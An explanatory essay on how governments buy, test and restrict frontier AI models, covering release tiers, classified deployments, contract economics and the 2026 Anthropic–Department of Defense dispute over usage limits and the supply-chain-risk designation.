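# Government purchasing of AI and the withholding of frontier models from public release

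## Forms of release and forms of secrecy

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all American, are among the few companies that build such models, and most people use them through an app or a website. Governments buy the same models as other customers, but they also install them on secret networks, test some of them before release, and occasionally ask or order a developer to limit who may use one. Over the same period, developers have kept some of their strongest models from the general public. Checking whether governments are taking the frontier for themselves first requires defining "released" and "secret", because both words are used loosely.

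### From open weights to the developer's own machines

Training an AI model produces its weights, the numbers (often many billions) that determine how it responds. Whoever holds the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. Everyone else can use it only in the ways the developer allows. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's servers, open to programmers through an interface, downloadable, and fully open. Solaiman argued that each step towards openness helps outside auditors and researchers but weakens the developer's control over misuse. Her scheme covers the models of 2026, except for versions that a developer builds only for a government.

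Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are at the open end of the range. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), reports that one of these, Alibaba's Qwen, is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Solaiman reserves the label "fully open" for the rarer models whose developers also publish the training data and other components. Developers cannot recall weights once people have copied them, and users can strip out the safety controls.

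A public release makes a model available to any user, paying or free. Releasing open weights is one way to do this, but more often the developer keeps the weights and sells access through an app or a programming interface. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 this way in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as configurations of a single model with different levels of safeguards. (A system card is a developer's published report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards.) Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is a restricted release, open only to selected users. The public can therefore use the model but not all of its capabilities, and counting models only as "released" or "unreleased" would miss this.

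Government-only models are more restricted. In June 2025 Anthropic announced, in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), a set of models built exclusively for US national security agencies, with access limited to people who work in classified environments. The most restricted are privately held models, which a developer uses or tests but offers to no outside customer. Solaiman's examples, which end in 2022, include DeepMind's language model Gopher, which the public knew about but only DeepMind could study. Her scale ends with models known only to a small group within the company, for which no example is possible.

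Solaiman and most of those who followed her wrote about choices that developers make. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which proposes that regulators run access tiers, reviews three of the main works on release and observes that all of them concern "decisions a developer makes about its own interface". Once a government is both a large customer and a tester, the developer may no longer be the only one making those decisions.

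Access to a model is also separate from knowledge about it. Solaiman distinguished the model itself from the material that outsiders need to judge its risks, such as evaluation results and a description of the training data. A developer can sell a model worldwide while publishing almost nothing about it, or describe in detail a model that no outsider may use.

### Four meanings of "secret model"

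A government classifies information by making it secret under formal rules and limiting access to cleared people who need it. Newspapers and officials use "secret" more loosely for AI, to describe four different situations.

In the strictest form of secrecy, the weights are classified. This can happen when an agency trains a model on secret material, since the model may reproduce parts of its training data. In December 2026 the software company Salesforce launched Missionforce Foundry, which lets agencies train and adapt models inside classified and air-gapped systems (systems with no connection to outside networks) and keep ownership of the resulting weights, as Help Net Security reported in *Salesforce lets agencies train AI models within their own security boundaries* (2026). The starting point may be an open-weight model that anyone can download. Public evidence on this form of secrecy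 is bound to be limited, and a launch announcement shows only that a vendor offers the capability, not that an agency has such a model in service.

Judging by the public record, ordinary commercial models on classified networks are much more common. These government computer networks are approved for secret data, and the US military labels them Impact Levels 6 and 7. Eight companies agreed in 2026 to put their products on them, DefenseScoop reported in *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the outlet that the deal would give military users "the same capabilities civilians have in their everyday lives". In these cases the government keeps the use of the model secret: the questions, the documents and the decisions that follow.

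A third possibility is that the model is for sale but the test is secret. In Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyber operations, and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A model may cross that threshold and then go on general sale without the public learning what the threshold was. In an older case, secret material helped shape a public product. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, worked with Anthropic on a classifier, a program that sorts worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Because the agency had to keep certain information classified, Anthropic used example prompts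 from the agency to generate hundreds of artificial test cases. The classifier reached 96% accuracy in preliminary testing, and Anthropic runs it on Claude traffic.

Finally, a developer may keep a model private for its own reasons, with no government rule involved. Solaiman lists competition, intellectual property and fear of misuse among the usual reasons. The developer can end this kind of secrecy whenever it likes, whereas only the government can declassify a model.

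Some cases resist sorting. On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other US cyber offices confirmed that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use, as The Paypers reported in *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). They did not identify the cryptography, and added that they saw no immediate and widespread threat to it. An outsider cannot tell whether someone classified the details or whether the agencies and companies simply agreed to keep quiet while engineers work on repairs. (The "SI" in the title stands for "super intelligence". An executive order of September 2026 told agencies to use that term for AI in official communications, according to TechRadar, in *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The order kept the existing legal definition of AI, so the new word implies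 no new kind of system.)

### Claude, public and secret at once

Several of these situations can apply to one product line at the same time, and Anthropic's Claude is the clearest example. Anyone can open an account and use the public version, while a secret version, Claude Gov, by Anthropic's description refuses less often when it handles classified material. Claude Gov's users are also partly secret, since Anthropic described them as agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" but named none. *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (Washington Technology, 2025) cites an unnamed person as saying that the models can run in top secret environments. A year later, the NSA became known as a user of the restricted Mythos 5 only because *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that parts of the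 agency had lost the model.

Test results are also partly secret. At a Senate hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said that a Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", citing the head of the NSA. Twelve days later, a US official confirmed to the Associated Press that the model had found weaknesses (*Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The public therefore has a second-hand claim, with no account of which systems the testers chose or how much access they gave the model at the start, and both details would affect what "broke into" means.

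Claude Gov, from 2025, and Mythos, from 2026, are different models in the Claude family. Within that family, though, selling models to the public did not prevent a secret version, secret users or secret results.

A restricted release to state users can still leave a record that others can follow. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives selected defenders access to its cybersecurity models, and OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the EU's cyber agency ENISA and the French agency ANSSI among those with access. ENISA used the models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, and fixes for all four are public. OpenAI is advertising its successes here, so its account is no guide to what went unreported.

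### Who buys and who tests

Five public bodies recur in the evidence.

- The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, runs the US armed forces and is the largest security buyer of AI.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), a part of that department, collects foreign signals intelligence and protects secret government systems. Its director decides which models count as covered frontier models, and one of its top officials has said that it wants access to "all" models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.
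- CAISI is the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models. It began as the AI Safety Institute and became CAISSI in autumn 2026. Its budget is $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).
- The General Services Administration negotiates purchases on behalf of US federal agencies, mostly civilian ones.
- The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the British government, on roughly eight times CAISI's budget.

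A government can acquire a model in three main ways. It can sign a contract with the developer, as the Department of Defense did in the summer of 2025 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, for up to $200 million each. It can use a cloud company that offers models on its approved servers; Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle were among the eight signatories of 2026. Or it can buy a contractor's product with a model inside. Claude reached the military's classified networks this way, in software from the data-analysis company Palantir, while Anthropic also held a direct agreement with the department.

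The way an agency obtains a model affects who sets the terms. In a direct contract, the developer and the agency negotiate with each other. When the agency buys through a contractor, the developer's conditions have to be passed on in the contractor's agreement, and the spending may appear under the contractor's name. Open-weight models give the developer a still weaker connection to the agency, which can download one without paying the developer. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said in 2026 that it had sought out open-source as well as proprietary suppliers, after finding it "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner".

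### Withholding before the government contracts

State demand may cause developers to withhold models, or it may accompany withholding that they would have chosen anyway. The second is at least possible, because OpenAI withheld a model in 2019 with no large government contract in prospect.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (weights) trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI declined to release the full model because it feared malicious uses such as fake news and spam. It released a much smaller version, with 124 million parameters. In May it named this approach "staged release", meaning the gradual release of a family of models so that people have time to study each one. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month and one with 774 million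 in August. The full model followed on 5 November, as The Next Web reported in *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

During the interval, OpenAI shared the unreleased model with four research organisations for study. In a Cornell survey, people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the next-largest version, which made OpenAI more willing to release it. But a centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", which it later gave as the reason for its confidence in releasing the weights. Secrecy was also becoming less effective. In August OpenAI had reported speaking with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. According to MIT Technology Review, some researchers had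 dismissed the exercise as a publicity stunt.

The government played a small part in GPT-2's delayed release. OpenAI suggested that governments should monitor the spread of such technology, and the Department of Defense's $200 million contracts were six years away. The case shows that a developer can hold a model back without a state buyer, but it is limited evidence about 2026, because OpenAI released the weights to everyone for free after nine months and had no paid service built on the model to protect.

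RUSI sees the limits on Mythos as a consolidation of what began with GPT-2, with the state's claim to a first look as the new element. It also suggests that giving the government early access may help a company win contracts, which gives developers a commercial reason to offer it. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, likewise reported that technology companies were pitching safety ideas to the White House to keep receiving federal contracts. Both accounts describe a motive, but neither shows a developer keeping a model from the public because an agency wanted to buy it.

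A model that finds software flaws within hours is both risky to publish and attractive to the NSA, so restriction and state interest will tend to appear together even if neither causes the other. Timing helps to show whether state interest led to the restriction, since a developer that closed access before any agency asked was probably acting on its own judgement. What later happens to the model also helps, as does the behaviour of developers that have no security contracts to lose. It also matters whether agencies get a stronger model than the public or the same one with fewer refusals.

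Government purchasing is also distinct from government orders, which can remove a model from public use without any purchase. In June 2026, the Commerce Department issued an export control directive ordering Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by cutting off all its customers, and the public lost access to the models within days.

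## What government demand is worth to an AI developer

A government could most simply take a frontier model off the market by outbidding everyone else. A developer that earned more from one agency than from all its other customers would have a commercial reason to serve only that agency. Contract records and the accounts that Anthropic published before selling shares to the public allow a rough comparison, in which the government pays far less than the other customers combined. The benefits a developer gets from a government besides money are harder to value.

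### What the contracts pay

The Department of Defense's four agreements of summer 2025 are the best known. Its AI office, CDAO (2025), described the $200 million in each as a ceiling, the most the department may spend. The department initially obligated, or legally committed itself to pay, about a hundredth of that. Its official notice, *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), lists obligations of $1,999,998 each to Anthropic, Google's public-sector arm and AIQ Phase, apparently the company through which xAI contracts. OpenAI's award, a month earlier, also began with just under $2 million, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. The four ceilings total $800 million, and the initial obligations total about $8 million.

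The department can add money later, but by the spring of 2026 it had added almost none to OpenAI's agreement. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal contract data, still showed $2.0 million obligated on 31 March 2026. The department had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its recorded potential value by one dollar. US Cyber Command committed more money in a less well-known award, giving OpenAI $3.5 million in October 2025 for what HigherGov's *HB00012690001* lists only as "AI platform training".

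These records leave out classified contracts and do not show what agencies pay for models through cloud companies and contractors. Anthropic's estimates are a better guide to the total. It gave them to a federal court in March 2026, after the department had designated it a supply-chain risk (a finding that bars a supplier's products from some or all government work). Its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, expected the company to lose more than $150 million a year in recurring revenue from existing and expected Defense contracts. Anthropic had expected more than $500 million from the whole public sector in 2026, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that the company's revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up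 to a full year) passed $19 billion in March.

On those figures, the public sector accounted for less than 3% of Anthropic's revenue, and the Department of Defense for less than 1%. Both shares are rough because they compare revenue expected for the year with a run rate that was rising every week. They are unlikely to be much too low, since Anthropic was trying to convince a judge that it stood to lose a great deal. Ramasamy also projected that public-sector business would reach several billion dollars within five years, but the rest of the company was growing just as fast.

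The same pattern appears in civilian purchasing, where developers have charged almost nothing. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA, 2025) announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches of the federal government for $1. At that price, the company was clearly seeking something other than revenue from the sale. GSA reported that as such introductory offers expired in 2026, it negotiated a discounted price for ChatGPT that depends on how much each agency uses.

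Totals for government AI spending are much larger, but most of that money does not go to developers of frontier models. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) counted 1,743 federal contracts between September 2023 and March 2026 whose descriptions mention AI. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion under them, and their potential value was $91.8 billion, of which the Department of Defense accounted for 98.9%. Such contracts were counted whether the agency was buying a frontier model, a consultant's time or a drone.

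For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the department asked for $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems. Of this, $46 billion was for a multi-year "sovereign AI arsenal", MeriTalk reported, and would mainly buy buildings and chips. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion plan for secure data centres and supercomputers, all owned by the government. This plan probably overlaps with the $46 billion. The $46 billion also depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending by a simple majority, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. In mid-October, Congress had passed neither a reconciliation bill nor the regular defence budget, and the government was running on stopgap funding, according to Defense Daily's *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation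 With At Least $350 Billion For Defense* (2026).

The US government dominated the early market for integrated circuits, the chips that pack many components onto one piece of silicon. John Tilton's *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971) put the defence share of US production at 100% in 1962, when missile and space programmes were almost the only customers willing to pay about $50 for a chip. The share fell to 72% by 1965 and 37% by 1968, when the average price was down to $2.33. Government purchases kept growing, but commercial demand grew faster. Frontier AI, by contrast, already had a large commercial market when the military began buying it. Chip makers went on to sell to everyone even though the state had once been their whole market, so a customer that provides a few per cent of revenue has little hope of buying exclusivity with money alone.

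### An illustration: one month off the market

A simple calculation shows how little a contract of this size can buy. Suppose a developer finishes a new model and holds it back from the public for a month, in return for a government contract. The cost is the revenue that would have come in only if the new model had been on sale. If customers keep paying for the older model in the meantime, that revenue is not lost. The developer breaks even when

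share of revenue lost = contract value ÷ monthly revenue.

According to the news aggregator Particle News, Anthropic reported annualised revenue of $47 billion in May 2026, which is about $3.9 billion a month. A $200 million contract is about 5% of that monthly revenue, so a month's delay in release would cost Anthropic more than the contract is worth if it reduced that month's revenue by more than 5%.

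Later figures lower the threshold. Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year in its prospectus (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Bloomberg, as cited by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

| Revenue figure (2026) | Per month | Break-even against the $200 million ceiling | Break-even against the $2 million obligated |
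|---|---|---|---|
| First-half average | $2.7 billion | 7.4% | 0.07% |
| Run rate stated in May | $3.9 billion | 5.1% | 0.05% |
| Third-quarter average | $5.6 billion | 3.6% | 0.04% |

How much revenue depends on the newest model is not public, but Anthropic's third quarter gives some idea. Its revenue grew 45%, which Mowshowitz considered disappointing and attributed largely to models that compared badly with those of its rivals. If growth had been 40%, the company would have taken in about $580 million less over the quarter, close to three times the contract ceiling. Delaying a release could therefore cost more than the contract would bring in, even if the delay slowed growth only slightly.

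The calculation compares revenues, but a developer cares about profit. Computing and infrastructure costs were 55% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. If withholding a model saved all of those costs, the third-quarter threshold would rise from 3.6% to about 8%. But withholding it would save much less, because some of the costs are for training and Anthropic must pay for much of its rented capacity even if it goes unused. The calculation also leaves out the cost of serving the government.

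A longer delay widens the gap. If 30% of revenue depended on the newest model (an assumption chosen only to show scale), keeping it from the public for a year would cost the developer about $20 billion in revenue at third-quarter rates. That is nearly three times the total that federal agencies had obligated under the contracts Denford and his colleagues counted.

However, partial withholding, as with Fable and Mythos, is much cheaper. Few ordinary customers pay for the cyber and biology capabilities that Fable's safeguards block, so the lost revenue may well fall below the break-even point. A government might therefore be able to pay a developer enough to keep a few capabilities restricted, even though it is implausible that it could pay enough to keep a whole frontier model from the public.

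### What the contract value leaves out

Beyond the contracts themselves, developers want government customers partly for the sake of their reputation. A bank or hospital that sees a security agency using a model may take this as evidence that the model is safe to rely on. The evidence for this effect comes mainly from what happened when Anthropic lost the government's approval. Its chief commercial officer, Paul Smith, told the court that more than 100 business customers had written in with doubts, that talks with financial institutions worth about $180 million had run into trouble, and that one financial technology company had halved a $10 million contract. The chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, estimated that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", many times the value of the Defense contracts.

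Anthropic made those forecasts while seeking a court order, and the worst of them did not come true in the following months. Its annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion during the dispute, Quartz reported. Revenue might have grown faster with the government's support, but the increase shows that a frontier developer can lose its largest security customer and keep growing.

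Political protection may be worth more than reputation, because a government can stop sales altogether. The export control directive of June 2026 cut off every customer's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. At third-quarter revenue, a one-week stoppage of about 15% of sales would cost $200 million. Fortune (2026) quoted a commentator who thought OpenAI might now hesitate to ship its next model for fear of losing billions to a similar order. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors it could lose revenue and customers because of government actions and attitudes. A developer that fears such losses has a reason to withhold a model when officials ask, regardless of how much the government pays it.

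It is less clear whether being a supplier protects a developer, because government contracts and political favour have not always gone together. Anthropic had a $200 million agreement and a model on classified networks when the department turned against it. xAI won its award shortly after President Trump had threatened to cancel the government contracts of its owner, Elon Musk (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*).

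Governments also hold secret information about threats that developers cannot get elsewhere. CDAO said its awards would help the companies "understand and address critical national security needs". In one public example, Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration used such knowledge to build a nuclear classifier, but this was joint safety work, and it improved a model that Anthropic was selling to everyone. A developer may conclude from such information that some capability is too dangerous to release, but the information gives it no obvious reason to keep the rest of the model private.

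Government help with electricity and chips could be very valuable to developers that are short of both. The budget request includes a National Security Investment Fund, partly for energy systems. The government would own the computers in its proposed data centres, but a developer whose model ran on them could serve military users without using its own capacity. The scale is modest next to what developers are already buying. Anthropic has signed agreements worth up to $807 billion for computing over the coming decade, according to a New York Times tally cited by The Indian Express. The whole $46 billion request equals about 6% of that amount.

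Scarce computing capacity is the most plausible economic reason for a narrow release. A very large model may need so many chips per answer that its developer cannot serve millions of people at once. Particle News reported in the spring of 2026 that demand had strained Anthropic's supply. It makes sense for a developer short of capacity to serve a few customers who pay a high price, and security agencies are natural candidates. But scarcity would favour governments only if they paid more per answer than a bank or a drug company would, and there is no sign of that in public prices.

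The shortage may also be temporary. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic expected SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, to finish delivering rented capacity in December 2026, at a cost of about $3.1 billion a month. Anthropic needs many paying customers to cover that cost.

### Rivals, investors and open models

A developer that withholds a model also risks losing customers to a competitor that releases one as good. Anthropic's third quarter shows how serious that risk is, since customers could turn to OpenAI's models. They can also switch quickly. Smith told the court that one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in a project for the Food and Drug Administration, which ended an expected $100 million in business. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* quotes a software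 executive who said that companies that had planned for any supplier to disappear "barely noticed" the June shutdown. But in a survey of 500 US executives that the article cites, 47% said their company would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut down overnight. Companies that dependent take longer to leave a developer, but they also have a reason to find a second supplier.

Investors also push towards release. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reported that, before the company's listing in November 2026, some investors cut their valuation of it from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after seeing some of its financial details. A company valued that highly has to keep growing quickly, and a strong model that earns nothing for two quarters would be hard to explain to shareholders. Shareholders cannot force a release, however, because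 the founders control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on key matters, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Anthropic also disclosed that it had put off training a powerful new model over security concerns, which shows that it will accept some delay without being paid for it.

Open-weight models make exclusive access less valuable to both the agency and the developer. An agency gains no advantage from sole access to a model if its adversaries can download one that is equally good, and the developer cannot charge extra for keeping it off the market. The Department of Defense is itself buying from companies in the open-weight market. TechSpot reported that its 2026 agreements for classified networks include deals with Nvidia, which makes the open Nemotron models, and Reflection AI, a start-up that had not yet released a model when it signed. Chinese companies also distribute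 open models around the world, and no American contract can withdraw those.

The strength of this pressure depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. If they are a few months behind, exclusive access gives an agency a few months' advantage. That may be enough in cyber operations, where whoever finds a flaw first can exploit or repair it before anyone else knows it exists. The case for a government paying for exclusive access is therefore strongest for a short period and a narrow set of capabilities.

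## How purchasing terms become rules for developers

Even a customer that provides less than 3% of a developer's revenue can attach conditions to what it buys, and conditions in government contracts can reach companies that never signed them. No federal law requires a licence to build or release a frontier model, and Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of models before release, expressly states that it does not create such a requirement. *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Jessica Tillipman, 2026) argues that purchasing can impose much the same requirement, because the government is the largest buyer, writes the purchasing rules and decides who may sell.

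### From preference to requirement

Tillipman describes three routes, and the most visible is through Congress. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. It does not regulate what vendors sell to anyone else, but vendors who wanted federal business had to document that their products met the standard. Other public bodies and private companies began asking for the same documents, and vendors found it cheaper to build one accessible product than to maintain separate federal and commercial versions.

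The executive branch can also act without Congress. The president issues an order, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turns it into instructions for agencies, and officials write those into the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, or into interim guidance until they update the rulebook. FedRAMP, a programme that checks the security of cloud services, began as OMB guidance. It quickly became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to the government, and Congress later put it into law.

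The Department of Defense's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which sets security levels for contractors that handle sensitive information, developed more slowly. Tillipman traces it to a 2010 executive order on controlled unclassified information. Industry lobbying narrowed the scheme and delayed it for years, but the department now writes it into contracts.

The least visible route requires only a single tender, with no new statute or regulation. An agency can give credit to bidders whose models have gone through the government's review, or a contracting officer can consider participation when judging whether a bidder is fit to hold the contract. A main contractor can also ask its suppliers to take part in the review.

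Such a preference can be a minimum condition, which Tillipman calls a floor, or a scoring advantage, which she calls a discriminator. A bidder that fails a minimum condition is disqualified. A scoring advantage leaves everyone eligible, but it can change behaviour sooner. Suppose an agency scores bids out of 100 and gives five points for taking part in the review. A developer that stays out must beat participating rivals by more than five points on everything else, so it has a reason to join before it is required to. Once all the serious bidders have joined, the agency can make participation compulsory without losing a supplier.

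Purchasing officials have reason to rely on a central review, because few of them can test a frontier model themselves and none wants to be responsible for choosing the one that causes a major cyber incident. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to support evaluations for USAi, the General Services Administration's platform through which agencies try out and adopt AI. However, Tillipman's precedents come from neighbouring fields, so her argument about frontier models is a forecast. The CMMC case also suggests that suppliers can considerably delay such a requirement.

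### Down the supply chain

The Energy Department's 2026 AI clause began with an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government, which OMB followed with a memo on "unbiased AI principles". The department then told its contracting officers to put a matching clause into applicable contracts. According to Tillipman, the department treats compliance as material to winning an award and getting paid, and warns that it may terminate the contract of a company that does not comply.

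The clause also flows down, meaning that contractors must impose it on subcontractors at every tier. For example, an engineering company working for the Energy Department might hire a software firm whose product uses a developer's model through a programming interface. The engineering company accepts the clause and passes it to the software firm, which then needs assurances from the developer. The developer has no contract with the department, but it must satisfy the department's terms or risk losing the software firm as a customer.

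Contractors may pass terms down to their suppliers even when no clause requires it. The False Claims Act penalises false claims for public money, so a company that certifies compliance to the government can face liability if a supplier's failure makes the certification untrue. Tillipman expects contractors to protect themselves by adding duties to their agreements with AI suppliers, such as incident reporting, cooperation with audits and limits on training with government data.

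Whether such terms change the product that the public uses depends on how much it costs to keep a separate version for government. Section 508 was so effective because vendors built accessibility into everything rather than pay for two product lines. AI developers already run separate lines for government, as Anthropic does with Claude Gov, and they can change a usage policy for one customer at almost no cost. A government term about use can therefore apply only to government work, whereas a term about how a developer trains or tests its models would be harder to confine.

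### The two uses that Anthropic refused

The Department of Defense's dispute with Anthropic is the best-documented case of a government trying to impose a purchasing term on a frontier developer. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts it from emails, declarations and internal memos, and most of the facts are undisputed.

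US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The contractors that supplied it accepted a usage policy that was looser than the public one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see what the department asked the model. The limits did not alarm the department at first. While they were in force, its security agency granted Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

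In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department began negotiating over putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each in his emails to Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could cause, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A better model might remove his objection to weapons, but it would worsen the surveillance problem, which only new law or a contract term could deal with.

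On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. The department's position in one negotiation thus became a condition for all its AI suppliers, without any new statute. By then both sides were also arguing in public. Amodei published an essay that month calling for firm limits on AI abuses within democracies, and news outlets reported Hegseth's remark that the department would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars".

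Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to the undisputed account of Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He said that if Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. The court later pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

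### The designation and the ban

Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Department of Defense and others would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote that he was directing the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. On its face, this ban covered work unrelated to defence.

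The formal paperwork came afterwards. On 2 March Michael completed a four-page memorandum arguing that the department would be running a "black box" controlled by a hostile party that could disable or alter it in wartime. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The court found the email hard to reconcile with how he had described the company in his memorandum two days earlier.

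Civilian agencies acted without waiting for the paperwork. The General Services Administration and the Office of Personnel Management cut off Claude on the day of the president's post, and the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and others followed within days. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its nuclear classifier, issued stop-work orders.

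Hegseth's post went far beyond what the government later defended in court. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley, the Justice Department told the judge that the designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a Defense contract. It said contractors could keep using Claude for other work, and that those with a general licence could even use it to write software for a national security system.

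By then companies had reacted to the broader version. Trade associations told the court of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen", and of members who had no clear guidance on products built with Claude's help. A supplier has to guess what its largest customer will object to, and it may drop a subcontractor well before the law requires it.

### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. It challenged the designation under a military procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in the federal district court in northern California, along with the president's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. It challenged the parallel designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) of 2018 in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

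Anthropic won an early ruling in California on 26 March, when Judge Rita Lin (2026) suspended the measures before her and restored the position of 27 February. She left the department free to stop using Claude and lawfully move to another supplier. She thought this freedom undermined the government's argument, writing that if the worry was the chain of command, the department "could just stop using Claude". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reports that Michael called the decision "a disgrace" and claimed it contained dozens of factual errors. The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay, and the appeal has been on hold while the Washington case proceeds.

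The company did worse in Washington, where three judges refused on 8 April to suspend the FASCSA designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the argument on 19 May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

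Lin gave final judgment on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by penalising the company without a hearing. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in § 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model and had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model, but it still argued that it could not trust the company. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She permanently blocked the designation, MeriTalk reported.

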